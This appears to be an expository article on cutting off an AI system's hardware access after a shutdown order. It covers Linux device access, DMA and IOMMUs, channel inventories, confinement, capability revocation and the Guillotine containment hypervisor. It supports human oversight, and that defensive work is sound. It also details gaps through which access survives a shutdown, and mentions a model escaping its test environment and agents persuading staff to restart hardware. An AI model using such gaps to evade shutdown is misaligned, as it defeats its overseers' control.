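# Cutting off an AI system's access to hardware after a shutdown order

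## Why stopping the program does not end its access to hardware

A shutdown order is an instruction, from someone with authority, to stop a named AI system and end its access to hardware. Hardware here means the accelerators that do the system's arithmetic (usually graphics processors, or GPUs), its cameras and other sensors, any motors it drives, and the disks and network cards of the machines it runs on. The operator, the person or organisation that controls those machines, carries out the order by ending the access and then checking whether it has ended.

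Stopping the program is a sensible way to comply, and on most computers it takes one command and a fraction of a second, but it leaves some of the program's access to hardware in place. This is mostly because of how operating systems give programs access to devices, and only partly because of anything peculiar to AI. For example, if a word processor crashes halfway through a print job, the printer keeps printing.

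Two days after OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that one of its models had escaped its test environment and broken into the company Hugging Face, two members of the US Congress introduced an AI Kill Switch Act, according to IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that in August the UK's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations to make sure they can immediately halt the activity of an agent, an AI system that acts through software tools. In October, three US agencies published guidance that lists the unauthorised manipulation of physical actuators, such as motors, among its example incidents, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*.

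### How software reaches a device

A running program, called a process, normally reaches a device by sending a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system. The kernel passes the request to a driver, the code that operates that kind of device. On Linux, most devices appear as files. The process opens the device's file and gets back a file descriptor, a number that it includes in every later request.

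The driver controls the device through registers, small storage cells on the device itself. Writing a value to one register might start a motor, and reading another might return a temperature. The processor reaches these registers at memory addresses reserved for them, much as it reaches ordinary memory. A mapping makes this possible. It is a table entry that lets a program or device reach a range of memory or device registers without requesting access again. For slow devices, only the driver needs a mapping to the registers. For fast ones, the driver often gives the process its own mapping so the process can issue commands without going through the kernel each time.

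Accelerators take their commands from a queue. A process writes a batch of commands into memory and then writes to a register to notify the device, which works through the batch independently. By the time the device reaches the last command, the process may be doing other work or may have ended.

The data mostly travels by direct memory access (DMA), in which a device reads or writes memory without the processor handling each transfer. The Linux kernel documentation's *VFIO* page, which covers giving programs direct use of devices, divides a device's interface into register access, interrupts (signals from the device to the processor) and DMA. It describes DMA as by far the most critical of the three for security, because a device with unrestricted access to memory can read or overwrite anything in it.

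The IOMMU is the hardware unit that checks and translates the memory addresses that devices use. If its tables hold no entry for an address, the transfer fails, so an operator can stop a device from reaching memory by deleting the device's entries. However, the IOMMU keeps copies of recent entries for speed, and a deleted entry may keep working until someone also removes its copies, a step called invalidation.

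An IOMMU is a good place to cut off access to hardware, but it gives only partial control. It does not control what an accelerator computes inside its own memory. Some devices can also pass data to each other without going through the IOMMU, so Linux assigns devices in groups that the hardware can isolate from everything else. It may therefore be impossible to isolate one device from others in its group. Linux also has a mode that gives programs access to devices with no IOMMU protection. An operator needs to know which of these limits apply to a given machine before relying on its IOMMU.

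Many servers add a hypervisor, software beneath the operating system that decides which hardware each guest, or virtual machine, may use. Each guest has its own kernel and drivers. The hypervisor may intercept every hardware request the guest makes, or it may assign a device to the guest outright for speed. With an assigned device, the guest's driver writes to real registers, and the hypervisor controls access mainly through the mappings it set up beforehand. On Linux, a guest with an assigned device is, to the host's kernel, just another program driving hardware directly. Commands run inside the guest and commands run on the host therefore act on different layers of the same access.

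### Granting access and using it

The kernel checks permission when a process opens a device. The process then holds a descriptor, and the kernel does not recheck the file's permissions each time the process uses the descriptor. For example, the Linux man-pages' *open(2)* entry explains that a process can create a read-only file and receive, from the same call, a descriptor that lets it write. The permission applies to future attempts to open the file. Deleting the file's name also leaves an existing descriptor intact.

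A process can use a GPU as soon as it opens the GPU's render node, the file Linux provides for computing and off-screen drawing, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *Userland interfaces* chapter. When Linux gives a program direct use of a device through its newer VFIO interface, the device only has to be bound to an IOMMU context before the program has full access.

The system checks access once, when granting it, and the holder then uses it thousands or billions of times without another check. An operator who withdraws the permission therefore prevents the next grant but may not stop the current use.

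How hard it is to stop the current use depends on the kind of access. Requests through a descriptor pass through the kernel, which could refuse them if instructed to. Use of a mapping bypasses the kernel, so someone has to remove the mapping itself. A device with a DMA mapping can keep reading and writing memory even if no process remains to request it.

Revocation means withdrawing access that was already granted, so that later attempts to use it fail. It differs from changing a permission, and some systems have a separate command for it. According to Debian's *REVOKE(2)*, FreeBSD's revoke() call invalidates every open descriptor for a file, after which nearly all operations on them fail. Enberg (2007), in *[RFC/PATCH] revokeat/frevoke system calls V5*, proposed something similar for Linux that also revoked shared mappings, which was necessary to close that faster route.

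Cutting off a modern GPU takes more steps. The Linux kernel documentation describes what a driver must do with a "wedged" device, one that it has given up trying to recover: disable DMA to system memory, shut off communication with other devices, invalidate existing mappings and reject new calls. These steps are meant to protect the rest of the machine from broken hardware, but they are also a fair list of what cutting off an accelerator involves, and removing permissions from the device file does none of them.

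Some experimental evidence supports cutting off access at the point of use. In *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, Zhu and Wang (2026) ran a small test suite in which an agent's task had already scheduled an action when the stop arrived. The action still went through in two runs that only cancelled the task, and in one that withdrew the authority at its source but did nothing at the receiving end. It failed in two runs that added a barrier at the receiving end. These were software simulations with no outside services attached, and Zhu and Wang explicitly exclude physical effects from their claims, so the result illustrates the mechanism but provides little evidence of how often the problem occurs.

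### Four things that "shutdown" can mean

"Shutting down" an AI system can mean stopping its computation, revoking its access to devices, removing its power, or erasing its data or weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). An operator can do any of these without doing all the others.

The stop button in agent software is usually meant to stop the computation, but it does not always do even that. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested the approval, cancellation and timeout controls of six widely used agent frameworks, the software that runs a model's tool calls, including LangGraph and the OpenAI Agents SDK. None of the six reliably prevented actions from taking effect after a pause, a cancellation or a timeout. One kept the caller waiting past the deadline and still let the action complete. Another refused to set a timeout on a tool it could not cancel, which seems the more honest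 design. Khan used minimal programs built to expose each fault, so the tests show that the faults exist and how they arise, but not how often they occur in ordinary use.

*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) describes trials in which someone pressed Ctrl-C during a 30-second command. In all three, the software immediately reported that it had aborted the command, but the command ran to the end and had its full effect.

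Removing power from a device stops it from executing commands or transferring data, even over paths that nobody listed. But it also stops everyone else's work on the machine, wipes memory that investigators may want, and can make a motor drop what it is holding. If nobody has changed the permissions, the AI system can regain access to its devices when the power returns.

Deleting the weights file from disk does little to cut off access, because the copy already loaded on the accelerator can keep running. Deletion also destroys evidence. In their October guidance, the US agencies ask operators to preserve model weights and the environments the agent ran in, as far as an investigation needs them, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

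*Guillotine (2025)*, a design for machines that confine dangerous models, defines different levels of isolation. At the level it calls probation, a hypervisor restricts which ports the model can use. At the offline level, physical kill switches disconnect network cables and power lines. Immolation, the last level, destroys the machines and the building services around them.

The subject here is revoking access to devices. Removing power matters because it is one way to do that, and sometimes the only dependable way.

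### One accelerator, one camera

Suppose a Linux server has one accelerator and one camera, and runs one AI agent as a single process. The agent has opened the accelerator and is sending it work. It has also started a recording program, which opened the camera and is saving pictures to disk. A shutdown order arrives, and the operator kills the agent's process.

The agent's own instructions stop almost at once, though a process waiting inside the kernel for a device may not exit until the wait is over. Once stopped, the agent can issue no new commands. The kernel closes the process's file descriptors and removes its memory mappings, so the process loses its own access to the accelerator.

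The accelerator still has work to do after the program stops. Suppose the agent had queued three computations and the device was halfway through the first. All three are in-flight operations, which are commands or transfers accepted before the cut but not yet finished. Depending on the driver, the two that have not started might be discarded, the running one might be allowed to finish, or the device might be reset. The running computation may also be copying results into the server's memory by DMA, and the kernel cannot safely give that memory to another program until the transfer ends.

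Changing the IOMMU's tables during such a transfer can also cause errors. Microsoft warns in its documentation of GPU isolation in Windows that switching from one set of mappings to another is fast but not atomic, so a transfer that arrives during the switch may go to the wrong address. Windows therefore lets pending work finish, sends the GPU nothing new, and requires the driver to keep the device silent on the bus until the switch is complete. An orderly cutoff has to allow time for these steps.

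The camera keeps recording. The recorder is a separate process with its own descriptor, and Linux does not end a process just because the one that started it has died. If the operator then removes all permissions from the camera's device file, the recorder keeps running because it opened the file hours ago. The same would happen if the agent had opened the camera itself and passed the descriptor to the recorder. Descriptors stay open by default when a process switches to a different program, and one process can pass a descriptor to another.

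In the comments on *revoke() and frevoke() (2006)*, at the Linux news site LWN, one reader hoped a revoke call would prevent people from leaving a program recording from a camera or sound card after they had logged out. Another suggested a short script to list the user's processes that have the device open and kill them. That would probably work in the example, as there is only one recorder and it does nothing to avoid being killed. It works less well if another process opens the camera after the script has listed the processes but before it kills them. The script also leaves the permissions unchanged, so anything that restarts the agent automatically will give it both devices again.

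Stopping the agent can even trigger a new task. *Safe AI Evaluation* (Lu, 2026) describes a program that starts a task when it stops receiving a regular signal from the agent. The operator has to know that this task exists and disable it before stopping the agent.

### Three tests of a reliable revocation

A revocation is reliable if it covers every channel, takes effect within a known time, and can be checked without trusting the AI system. Killing the agent's process in the example meets none of these conditions.

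A channel is any path by which the AI system can send commands or data to a device or receive data from it. The recorder is one if the agent, or anything acting for it, can access the pictures. Closing every channel is difficult because their number grows while an agent works, and they spread across more than one machine. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants in a workshop held by NIST, the US standards institute, said isolating a single host may not contain an agent that uses several tools and services. Closing nine channels out of ten may achieve very little if the tenth leads to a motor.

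The operator needs an upper limit on how long hardware access can last after a shutdown order, whatever the AI system was doing when the order came. The limit need not always be short. A minute may be fine for a camera that watches an empty corridor and far too long for a robot arm. In the Ctrl-C trials, the only limit was the time the command took to finish. Killing the process does not limit how long the accelerator's queue or the recorder can keep running.

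A report from the agent's own software is poor evidence that a shutdown has worked, since in those same trials the software reported an abort that had not happened. The disappearance of the process is better evidence, but Zhu and Wang point out that it establishes only that one process has terminated. Lu proposes an independent verifier that looks for running processes, pending tasks and remaining access, and that keeps its criteria and records where neither the agent nor the shutdown software can alter them. Such a verifier can be fairly simple, because it can check whether a process is still running without understanding what the agent was trying to do. But it confirms only the conditions it checks, so a verifier that did not check the camera would pass this server.

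The operator may be unable to establish whether some process still has the camera open. Zhu and Wang's protocol has a separate verdict for this, "indeterminate", under which the shutdown order remains unfulfilled, however long ago the agent stopped.

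## Listing the channels, and covering those that cannot be listed

The recorder in the camera example is easy to miss because the camera never appears among the agent's own open files. An operator who starts from the agent will find the accelerator and may stop there. Listing the processes that have the camera open reveals the recorder immediately. An inventory of channels needs both searches, one starting from the AI system and one starting from every device that the shutdown order covers.

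Writing the inventory before any order arrives helps, because there is still time to ask the people who run the network or the cameras. But programs constantly open and close devices, so the operator has to repeat the search once the order comes, and should first block new grants and new use of the old ones. Zhu and Wang illustrate why with two services that hand work to each other. The first reports that it has no outgoing messages, then sends one. The second reports that nothing has come in, then receives that message. Both reports were true when made, but neither includes the message. In Zhu and Wang's protocol, each service therefore starts refusing the withdrawn authority before it scans for leftover work.

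### What to write down

For each channel, the operator needs to know who holds the record of access, who can delete it, and whether the operator can read it. The table gives the usual answers for a Linux server, though they vary by product.

PCIe is the bus that joins accelerators, network cards and most fast disks to the processor. Accelerators often have a second set of links that join them to each other, called an interconnect, such as NVIDIA's NVLink. Remote memory access lets a network card read or write another machine's memory without involving that machine's processor. A management controller is a small separate computer on a server's motherboard that lets administrators control the server remotely.

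| Channel | Who holds the record | Who can delete it | Can the operator read it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register mappings held by programs | The kernel, in each process's memory map | The driver that made the mapping, or the kernel when the process exits | Yes on the host; mappings made inside a virtual machine appear only in that machine's kernel |
| Open device handles | The kernel, in each process's list of descriptors | The process itself, or the kernel when the process exits | Yes |
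| IOMMU mappings | The kernel or hypervisor that programs the IOMMU | The same kernel or hypervisor | Device groups, yes; single entries often only with debugging tools |
| The accelerator's own page tables | The accelerator's driver | The driver, or a reset of the device | Usually only a summary, such as which processes hold memory |
| Direct device-to-device transfers | The drivers of both devices | Both drivers, working together | Which pairs could connect, but often not which have |
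| Remote memory access over the network | The network card and its driver; the remote machine keeps a copy of the access key | The machine that offered the memory | Local entries, yes; remote copies of the key, no |
| Accelerator interconnects | The driver, and on larger systems the software that manages the switches | The same driver or software | Which pairs could connect, and on some products how much traffic has passed |
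| Management controllers | The controller's firmware | The controller's administrator | Accounts and settings, yes; the firmware's inner state, rarely |
| Networked sensors | The sensor, or a server that relays its data | Whoever administers the sensor or the server | Only if the operator administers it too |
| Other programs or people acting for the system | No single place; queues, schedulers, password issuers and staff each hold a part | Whoever runs each service or supervises each person | In part |

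A "yes" in the last column does not always mean the operator can tell which channels are in use. NVIDIA's *GPU troubleshooting* describes a command that prints one grid for PCIe and one for NVLink, each showing which pairs of GPUs in a server can reach each other's memory. On a healthy server with eight GPUs, every pair shows "OK", whether or not it is exchanging data.

Direct transfers between GPUs and network cards have a similar problem. An operator might check whether the kernel has loaded NVIDIA's module for them. If it has, the path is probably available. But recent Linux kernels offer another route that works without the module, so the operator learns little from its absence.

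IOMMU groups are easier to read. On Linux, an operator can look up a device's group and see what else is in it. The Linux kernel documentation gives an example in which someone wants to hand over one device but finds a second device and a bridge in the same group. Both devices sit behind the bridge, so their traffic appears to the IOMMU to come from the bridge. Because a group can have only one DMA owner at a time, it makes sense to give each group a line in the inventory, rather than each device.

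The operator should also look for devices running in Linux's mode without IOMMU protection. In one version of this mode, a program still creates mappings in a software table, but no hardware checks the device's transfers against them, so deleting the table's entries would not stop those transfers. The device files in this mode are easy to find because their names contain "noiommu".

The last row of the table takes the most work. Zhu and Wang list the things that can carry an agent's authority after its first process has ended, including child processes, login sessions, delegated passwords or tokens, queue entries, timers, reservations and records of failed jobs waiting to be retried. The operator can search for most of these on machines it runs, but to find arrangements the agent made with people, it can do little except ask them. If the agent persuaded an engineer on Monday to restart a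 robot on Tuesday, the only record may be in a chat message.

### Why the list may be incomplete

A person or program with permission to use an object can often authorise another to use it. Saltzer and Schroeder call this propagation in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a standard early survey. Access to devices can also be passed on. The Linux kernel documentation's *PCI Peer-to-Peer DMA Support* explains that a driver can wrap part of its device's registers or memory in a handle and give the handle to a program, which can pass it to the driver of a second device. The second device can then access that part of the first, but it would not appear in a list of programs that have opened the first device.

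Copying is hardest to trace where access depends on a capability, a token that names an object and carries the right to use it. Gligor (1979), in *Review and Revocation of Access Privileges Distributed Through Capabilities*, presented a general way to find and revoke copied capabilities. It requires the system to maintain a graph of who copied what, stored alongside each program that makes copies. The system has to start the graph before any copies are made. Otherwise the operator has no record to consult when the shutdown order arrives, and searching the whole system's memory would still miss copies on other machines.

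Some records are stored inside devices. An accelerator has its own page tables, and a network card has its own list of the memory that remote machines may use. The operator usually sees only what the driver reports having written there. Even a careful design can depend partly on the driver, as Windows does. According to Microsoft, the Windows graphics kernel tracks the memory it maps for the GPU through the IOMMU, including memory the driver allocates, but it relies on the driver to specify which ranges to map for some memory reserved by the firmware. The kernel checks that these ranges do not overlap memory that Windows manages, which is useful, but that part of the record still comes from the driver. IOMMU isolation for the GPU is also off by default on most PCs, so the operator first has to find out whether the record exists.

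Traffic inside a single device is even harder to list. A card may contain several devices, which Linux calls functions, and according to the kernel documentation, some cards have "backdoors between functions" that never reach the IOMMU. In *PCI/P2PDMA* (Helgaas, 2024), a mailing-list exchange among Linux PCI developers, one developer doubted that a message could loop back from one function to another on the same device. Another was not sure that the specification ruled it out, and the first knew of no direct statement either way. Since the developers who write this code could not settle the question from the specification, an operator is unlikely to find the answer by inspecting a server.

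Firmware raises the same difficulty on a larger scale. A management controller runs independently of the server's operating system, and the US National Security Agency (NSA, 2023) warned that its "highly privileged" firmware could let an intruder bypass the usual security tools, control the server remotely and alter data on any attached disk. The operator can read the controller's list of accounts and install firmware signed by its maker, but in most cases cannot examine what the firmware is doing. The NSA added that defences for these controllers are frequently overlooked. An inventory compiled only from inside the server's operating system may omit the controller.

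### Lampson's confinement problem

Programs can also signal to each other through resources that nobody meant to carry messages. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, considered a customer who runs somebody else's program on private data. The customer can restrict which files the program opens, but also wants to be sure that it passes nothing to the program's owner. Lampson called preventing such leaks the confinement problem.

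Lampson described three kinds of channels through which a program can leak information. The program may write to storage that the system maintains and another program can read. It may put extra information into a legitimate channel, such as a bill, that exists to carry some information to the owner. Or it may use what he called a covert channel, which is not intended to carry information at all, such as the program's effect on how busy the machine is.

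His remedy was to list every channel in the supervisor, the software that runs the machine, and then block each one. He thought the number of channels was surprisingly large but finite. He also wrote that there was unlikely to be a rigorous way to identify every channel in any system of even moderate complexity. For the sake of argument, he explicitly treated his own examples as a complete list. Computers have become vastly more complex since then, which has probably made listing every channel harder.

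Lipner replied to Lampson in 1975. According to a summary in Purdue University lecture slides, he argued that finding all the storage is difficult but possible, and that closing the storage and legitimate channels reduces efficiency only slightly. Closing covert channels, however, seemed to carry an unreasonable penalty. Lampson had already suggested a less burdensome fallback of limiting how much information a covert channel can carry and accepting some leakage.

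Lampson also gave a rule that does not require listing the channels. If a confined program cannot call any other program, including the operating system, it cannot leak. He called this total isolation and considered it impractical, because a program that cannot call the operating system can do very little. He therefore proposed a weaker rule, transitivity, under which any program that a confined program calls must also be confined unless the customer trusts it.

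Total isolation was impractical for Lampson's customer, who wanted the program to keep working, but it is practical for an operator with a shutdown order, who wants the program to stop. A covert channel carries only signals, so it cannot start a motor unless another program with access to the motor receives the signal and acts on it. The operator can therefore mostly ignore how signals might travel and concentrate on which programs could act on them. Under the transitivity rule, the operator also cuts off hardware access for any program that may have taken instructions from the AI system and that the operator has no independent reason to trust. The operator still has to work out which programs those are, and may have to cut off more of them than necessary.

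### Cutting at a boundary

The operator can choose a boundary that every path must cross and cut the paths there, without finding each one. In network theory, the set of crossing points is called a cut set.

Suppose that a server has eight accelerators and eight network cards, and that one PCIe link joins each of these 16 devices to a group of switches. Any two devices might exchange data directly. The number of possible pairs is

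$$\frac{16 \times 15}{2} = 120,$$

made up of 28 pairs of accelerators, 28 pairs of network cards and 64 pairs with one of each. Reviewing 120 pairs is tedious, and it would still miss data that travels from one device to another by way of a third. However, every one of these routes has to use the link of the device where it starts. If the operator disables the 16 links, all the routes fail, including any that nobody thought of. The operator does not have to know which of them were in use.

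The advantage grows with the size of the system, because the number of pairs rises roughly with the square of the number of devices. Thirty-two devices form 496 pairs but have only 32 links.

There are even fewer power feeds. If all 16 devices draw their power from the server and four cables supply the server, cutting those four cables stops all the devices and the processor.

The count of 16 is correct only if data can leave each device by just one route. If an interconnect also joins the accelerators, disabling the PCIe links leaves all 28 pairs of accelerators able to exchange data. They could no longer reach the network cards, but they might continue any work already loaded on them. If each accelerator's connection to the interconnect counts as one link, the operator must cut eight more links, or 24 in all, while the number of power cables stays at four.

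Which channels matter also depends on what the operator is trying to separate. Unplugging a cable from each of the eight network cards may keep data inside the server, but the AI system still has full use of its accelerators. That might be a sensible first step, but it would not satisfy an order to end access to hardware.

Depending on their configuration, PCIe switches can pass a transfer straight from one device to another without it crossing the IOMMU. Access Control Services (ACS) can make the switches send such transfers up through the processor, where the IOMMU checks them. Red Hat's *A Deep-dive into IOMMU Groups* explains that every level between the device and the IOMMU has to support ACS; if one level does not, the operator must assume that devices below that point can reach each other. Devices on the older PCI bus have no such protection, because any of them can claim a transfer,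 according to a proposed Linux patch on the testing service syzbot.

Many AI servers run with ACS off, because ACS slows traffic by sending it through the processor. NVIDIA tells operators who run without virtual machines to disable it, and AMD's *Troubleshooting for common GPU cluster networking issues* includes a check that it is off. Virtual machines need ACS, so NVIDIA says operators who use them cannot disable it. The same hardware may therefore have a usable IOMMU boundary when its owner rents it out as virtual machines and a leaky one when a single customer runs it directly.

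Sagar, describing a change to the Linux kernel, warns that Linux forms IOMMU groups only once, when it first discovers the devices, so changing ACS after the kernel has started can make the list of groups inaccurate. NVIDIA notes that for some switches the operator can turn ACS off from the running operating system and must do so again after each restart. On a server set up that way, the list may show two devices in separate groups even though the switch lets them exchange data directly. The operator should therefore check the actual ACS settings before relying on the list.

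A boundary relies on the claim that every path crosses certain points, and checking that claim still requires an inventory of the paths. Zhu and Wang's protocol blocks the withdrawn authority at a set of gateways that every registered path must cross. They state that their proofs assume the register is complete, so the proofs do not cover effects that travel by an unregistered path.

The claim is usually easier to check for a physical boundary than for a software one. Mappings and descriptors can change thousands of times a second, whereas cables stay in place for months and an inspector can count them. But someone could add a cable or a wireless card. A model might persuade a technician to install new hardware, so *Guillotine* calls for inspections that look for additions as well as damage to existing hardware.

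Shutting down a server through its operating system does not cut off its management controller. According to SecurityWeek's *CISA, NSA Share Guidance on Hardening Baseboard Management Controllers*, these controllers allow remote control of a server even when it is shut down, as long as it is connected to a power outlet. To cut off the controller too, the operator has to cut the feed from the outlet. Before that, the operator can at least keep the controller's network connection separate from the networks that the AI system uses, as the NSA recommends.

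Cutting the power also does not stop devices that draw their power from somewhere else. A networked camera on another circuit keeps recording, and a job that the agent sent to a rented server in another country keeps running. The boundary for the camera might be the network switch port it uses, and for the server it might be the account it is billed to, if closing the account stops the job. An operator is likely to need several boundaries, each around a different part of the system.

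### What a boundary costs

A wider boundary cuts off more of the paths that nobody listed, but it also disrupts more people who have nothing to do with the order. Switching off a whole rack, for example, also stops the neighbouring servers and perhaps the storage that other teams depend on.

Zhu and Wang discuss a version of this problem in which a worker program serves two clients and only one has lost its authority. Removing the worker stops the second client's legitimate work, but leaving it running may let it keep using the first client's withdrawn authority. In their protocol, the worker can continue only if the system moves each remaining operation, in a single step, to an authorisation that does not depend on the withdrawn one, and keeps a receipt. This is more precise than shutting off the hardware, but it works only if the system has recorded all along whose authority each operation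 uses. An operator without those records has to choose between stopping the second client's work and accepting the risk. The choice is much easier if nobody else uses the AI system's servers, because cutting them off then interrupts no one else's work.

The other main drawback of cutting power is the loss of evidence. A power cut wipes memory that may hold the agent's latest instructions, its queued commands and the passwords it was using. These would show which channels the agent had opened, so losing them can remove the best way to complete the inventory.

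*Guillotine* has a level called "severed", between restricting a model and switching everything off. At this level, the model cannot use any of its ports, the design's word for anything that carries data to or from the model, but its processors stay powered so that the hypervisor can read their memory. An operator without such special hardware can follow the same order by first cutting the network and device links, then copying whatever memory is readable, and finally removing power.

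Copying the memory of a large server takes time, and any path that the first cuts missed stays open until the copying is done. If one of those paths might lead to something dangerous, I expect most investigators would rather lose the memory. An operator can decide in advance, for each machine, whether to copy the memory and how long the copying may take.

### Recording a channel that stays open

Some channels will be neither on the list nor inside the boundary. Suppose the agent also received pictures from a neighbouring company's camera, through an account on that company's system. The operator can delete the local copy of the password, but cannot unplug the camera or see whether the agent gave the password to another service. Only the neighbour can close the account and check who has been using it.

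Such a channel should stay in the inventory. In Zhu and Wang's protocol, a service that offers no way to list or block its remaining work stays in the record as indeterminate, and nobody may quietly drop it. For the neighbour's camera, the entry would name the device and the account, what the operator has already tried, who at the other company can close the account, and when the operator asked them to. It should also describe the worst that someone could do through the channel. Waiting until morning may be acceptable if the account only gives a view of a car park, but if it could also open the gate, the operator has reason to telephone someone that night.

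The inventory should distinguish "none found" from "could not look", because an empty cell can mean either. An entry of "none found" should give the date and method of the search so that another person can repeat it, and an entry of "could not look" should name someone who could check.

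## Designs that revoke all access at one point

An operator who sets up a machine before the AI system runs on it can avoid much of this searching. The operator gives the system only a reference to the device, such as a number, that works through a component the operator controls. The system may copy the reference or pass it to other programs, but every copy works through the same component. One change there therefore ends all use of the device, including through copies nobody recorded.

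Suppose the agent knows the accelerator only as "device 7", and a table in the kernel links that number to the hardware. If the operator clears the entry, no program can use that number to reach the accelerator. The table is part of a mediation point, a component that every request to a device must pass through and that can refuse the request.

### An entry between the name and the device

Redell (1974), in *Naming and Protection in Extendible Operating Systems*, looked for a way to revoke access that people could freely share. He wanted anyone who held a capability to be able to pass it on, so that users of a large shared computer could build on each other's work. But he expected trust between users to change, for example when an employee left a company or a renter paid late. Renting was an especially hard case because a renter could sublet, and a capability might pass through several parties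 before it reached the program that used it.

In Redell's design, the owner of an object creates an intermediate object that points to it, and gives out capabilities only for the intermediate object. Every use of a capability has to follow that pointer, so when the owner disables the intermediate object, all of its capabilities stop working. The owner can also create a separate intermediate object for each recipient. An operator could then cut off an AI system's access to a camera without interrupting a security guard's program that uses a different intermediate object to show the picture.

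Revoking access this way stops a program from using the object, but it keeps anything it has already taken, such as pictures the agent has saved. Any program that received a direct capability before the owner set up the intermediate object also keeps its access.

The scheme depends on programs being unable to skip the intermediate step. Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 survey made this a general rule called complete mediation, which says that the system should check every access to every object for authority. They were sceptical of designs that save time by storing the result of an earlier check, because the system must then update the stored result whenever someone's authority changes. An open file descriptor is a stored result of this kind, and so is a mapping that the IOMMU has cached. Software does not have to inspect every access itself, since an IOMMU can check each transfer in hardware.

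According to *Issues in Capability-Based Architectures* (Levy, 1984), most capability systems use the number in a capability as an index into a central table, which records each object's location and size. Some earlier machines instead put this information in each descriptor, so every copy duplicated it. With a central table, the operator only has to change one entry to revoke access to an object.

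However, if the system deletes an object and reuses its table entry for a new one, an old capability may open the new object. For example, an operator might clear "device 7" on Monday, and on Tuesday the system might give the number 7 to a newly installed robot arm. An agent that kept the old reference could then access the arm. To prevent this, the system has to find and disable the old capabilities before it reuses a number, or never reuse numbers.

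Some systems took the second course by making the numbers very long. Hydra, a research system from the 1970s, used 64 bits. At 100 new objects every millisecond, a rate that Levy offers as an exercise, the numbers would last

$$\frac{2^{64}}{10^{5}\ \text{per second}} \approx 1.8 \times 10^{14}\ \text{seconds},$$

or nearly six million years. At the same rate, a 16-bit table like that of the Plessey 250, an early commercial capability computer, would run out in about two thirds of a second.

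### Kernels that can take access back

seL4 is a small operating system kernel that controls access to memory and devices through capabilities. Whenever a program copies a capability or uses one to create a new object, the kernel records the result in a tree. This is similar to Gligor's graph of copies, except that seL4 keeps the record inside the kernel, where programs cannot alter it. A program that holds a capability can ask the kernel to revoke it, and the kernel then deletes everything derived from it, wherever the copies have gone. If one of the deleted capabilities had mapped a device's registers into a program's memory, the kernel removes that mapping as well. One operation therefore closes both the ordinary route to the device and the fast one.

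The capabilities that the operation removes depend on where in the tree the operator starts. For most kinds of object, a copy of a copy becomes a sibling of the first copy, not its child. Revoking from a copy may therefore leave other copies untouched, so the operator should keep the original and give the AI system only copies. Revocation takes time on a large tree, and the kernel may interrupt it to handle other events. It makes sense to suspend the AI system first so that it cannot use the remaining capabilities or create new ones in the meantime.

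seL4's revoke also leaves in-flight operations running, and their DMA can continue unless the machine has an IOMMU and the kernel uses it.

The exokernel, a design from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gives each program fairly direct use of the hardware and leaves the kernel to do little more than protect programs from each other. In *Exokernel* (Engler, Kaashoek and O'Toole, 1995), the kernel first asks a program to return a resource, such as a page of memory, so that the program can choose which page to give up and save what it needs. If the program does not respond in time, the kernel breaks the binding between program and resource by force. It then records the loss in a list, called a repossession vector, so that the program can find out what it has lost.

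They had considered killing a program that missed the deadline, but rejected this because most programmers find it difficult to reason about strict time limits. That was a lenient choice for ordinary software, but an operator carrying out a shutdown order has less reason to be patient, since the request warns the AI system that it is about to lose a device and gives it time to act. The kernel could instead repossess the device without sending a request first.

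Each repossession takes from a program only the resource the kernel specifies, so ending all access means repossessing everything the program holds. The kernel has a list of these resources because it made the bindings. But the 1995 design also let the kernel guarantee each program a few pages of memory that it would not normally repossess, so that the program could recover. An operator would have to withdraw this guarantee too.

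### Barriers outside the program's processor

In seL4 and the exokernel, the kernel usually shares a processor with the programs it controls and relies on the processor to keep them apart. M3, a research system from Dresden that Asmussen and colleagues described in 2016, puts the barrier outside the processor core. Each core connects to the rest of the chip only through a small hardware unit called a data transfer unit. The kernel runs on its own core. At startup, it removes the other units' ability to configure themselves, after which only the kernel can set up the endpoints through which a core sends messages or reaches memory elsewhere.

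The kernel revokes access by changing the endpoints from outside. It does not need the core to run any particular code, so the method also works for an accelerator that cannot run its own kernel. If the kernel clears all of a unit's endpoints, the core behind that unit loses access to every other device and to all memory beyond its own.

After its endpoints are cleared, the core can still compute with whatever is in its local memory. This may not matter much when the order is to end access to a motor. But when the order is to end the use of an accelerator, the operator also has to stop or reset the accelerator, because it is itself one of the cores behind a unit. Clearing the endpoints also does not undo a message that another core has already received and may still act on.

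On an ordinary server, the nearest equivalent is an IOMMU domain, a set of memory mappings used by one or more devices. Detaching a device from its domain withdraws all the mappings from that device at once, so an operator does not need to know which programs created them or why. After invalidation, the device can no longer use them to reach the server's memory.

However, a program that has mapped the device's registers can still write to them, because the IOMMU checks traffic coming from the device, not traffic the processor sends to it. A motor controller that needs no data from memory might still act on those writes. The IOMMU also doesn't cover work inside the accelerator or direct paths between devices.

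The operator also needs to know which domain the device enters after it leaves the current one. Linux may return it to a default domain, which on some servers lets devices reach all of memory without translation. Detaching the device on such a server could give it more access than it had before. The device has to end up in a domain that blocks all access, and the order of the steps matters.

### Guillotine

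*Guillotine*, which Mickens, Radway and Netravali presented at a 2025 workshop on operating systems, combines a barrier outside the processor with a check on every request. They assume that the AI model may be trying to escape and may study the hypervisor to defeat it. Ordinary hypervisors share processor cores and caches with their guests, so a guest can sometimes learn about the hypervisor from traces left in that hardware.

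Guillotine has model cores, which run only the model's code, and hypervisor cores, which run only the hypervisor. Each kind has its own memory, and no wire lets a model core reach the hypervisor's memory. Private connections let a hypervisor core pause a model core, read and change its contents, run it one instruction at a time, or power it down. The hypervisor can also lock the model core's memory settings so the model cannot add new executable code while it runs.

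The model can reach a device, including a GPU, only through a port, which is a capability for that particular device. To use a port, the model writes a request into memory that it shares with the hypervisor and sends an interrupt. A hypervisor core examines the request and, if it looks reasonable, operates the device itself and puts the result in the shared memory. The hardware limits how often a model core can interrupt, so the model cannot overwhelm the hypervisor with requests.

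Guillotine rules out direct device assignment because every request must pass through the hypervisor before it reaches the device. It therefore bans SR-IOV, a feature of many network cards and accelerators that presents one physical card as several virtual ones so that each guest can drive its own without going through the hypervisor. As a result, the model has no mapping to the device's registers that could still work after the operator closes the ports.

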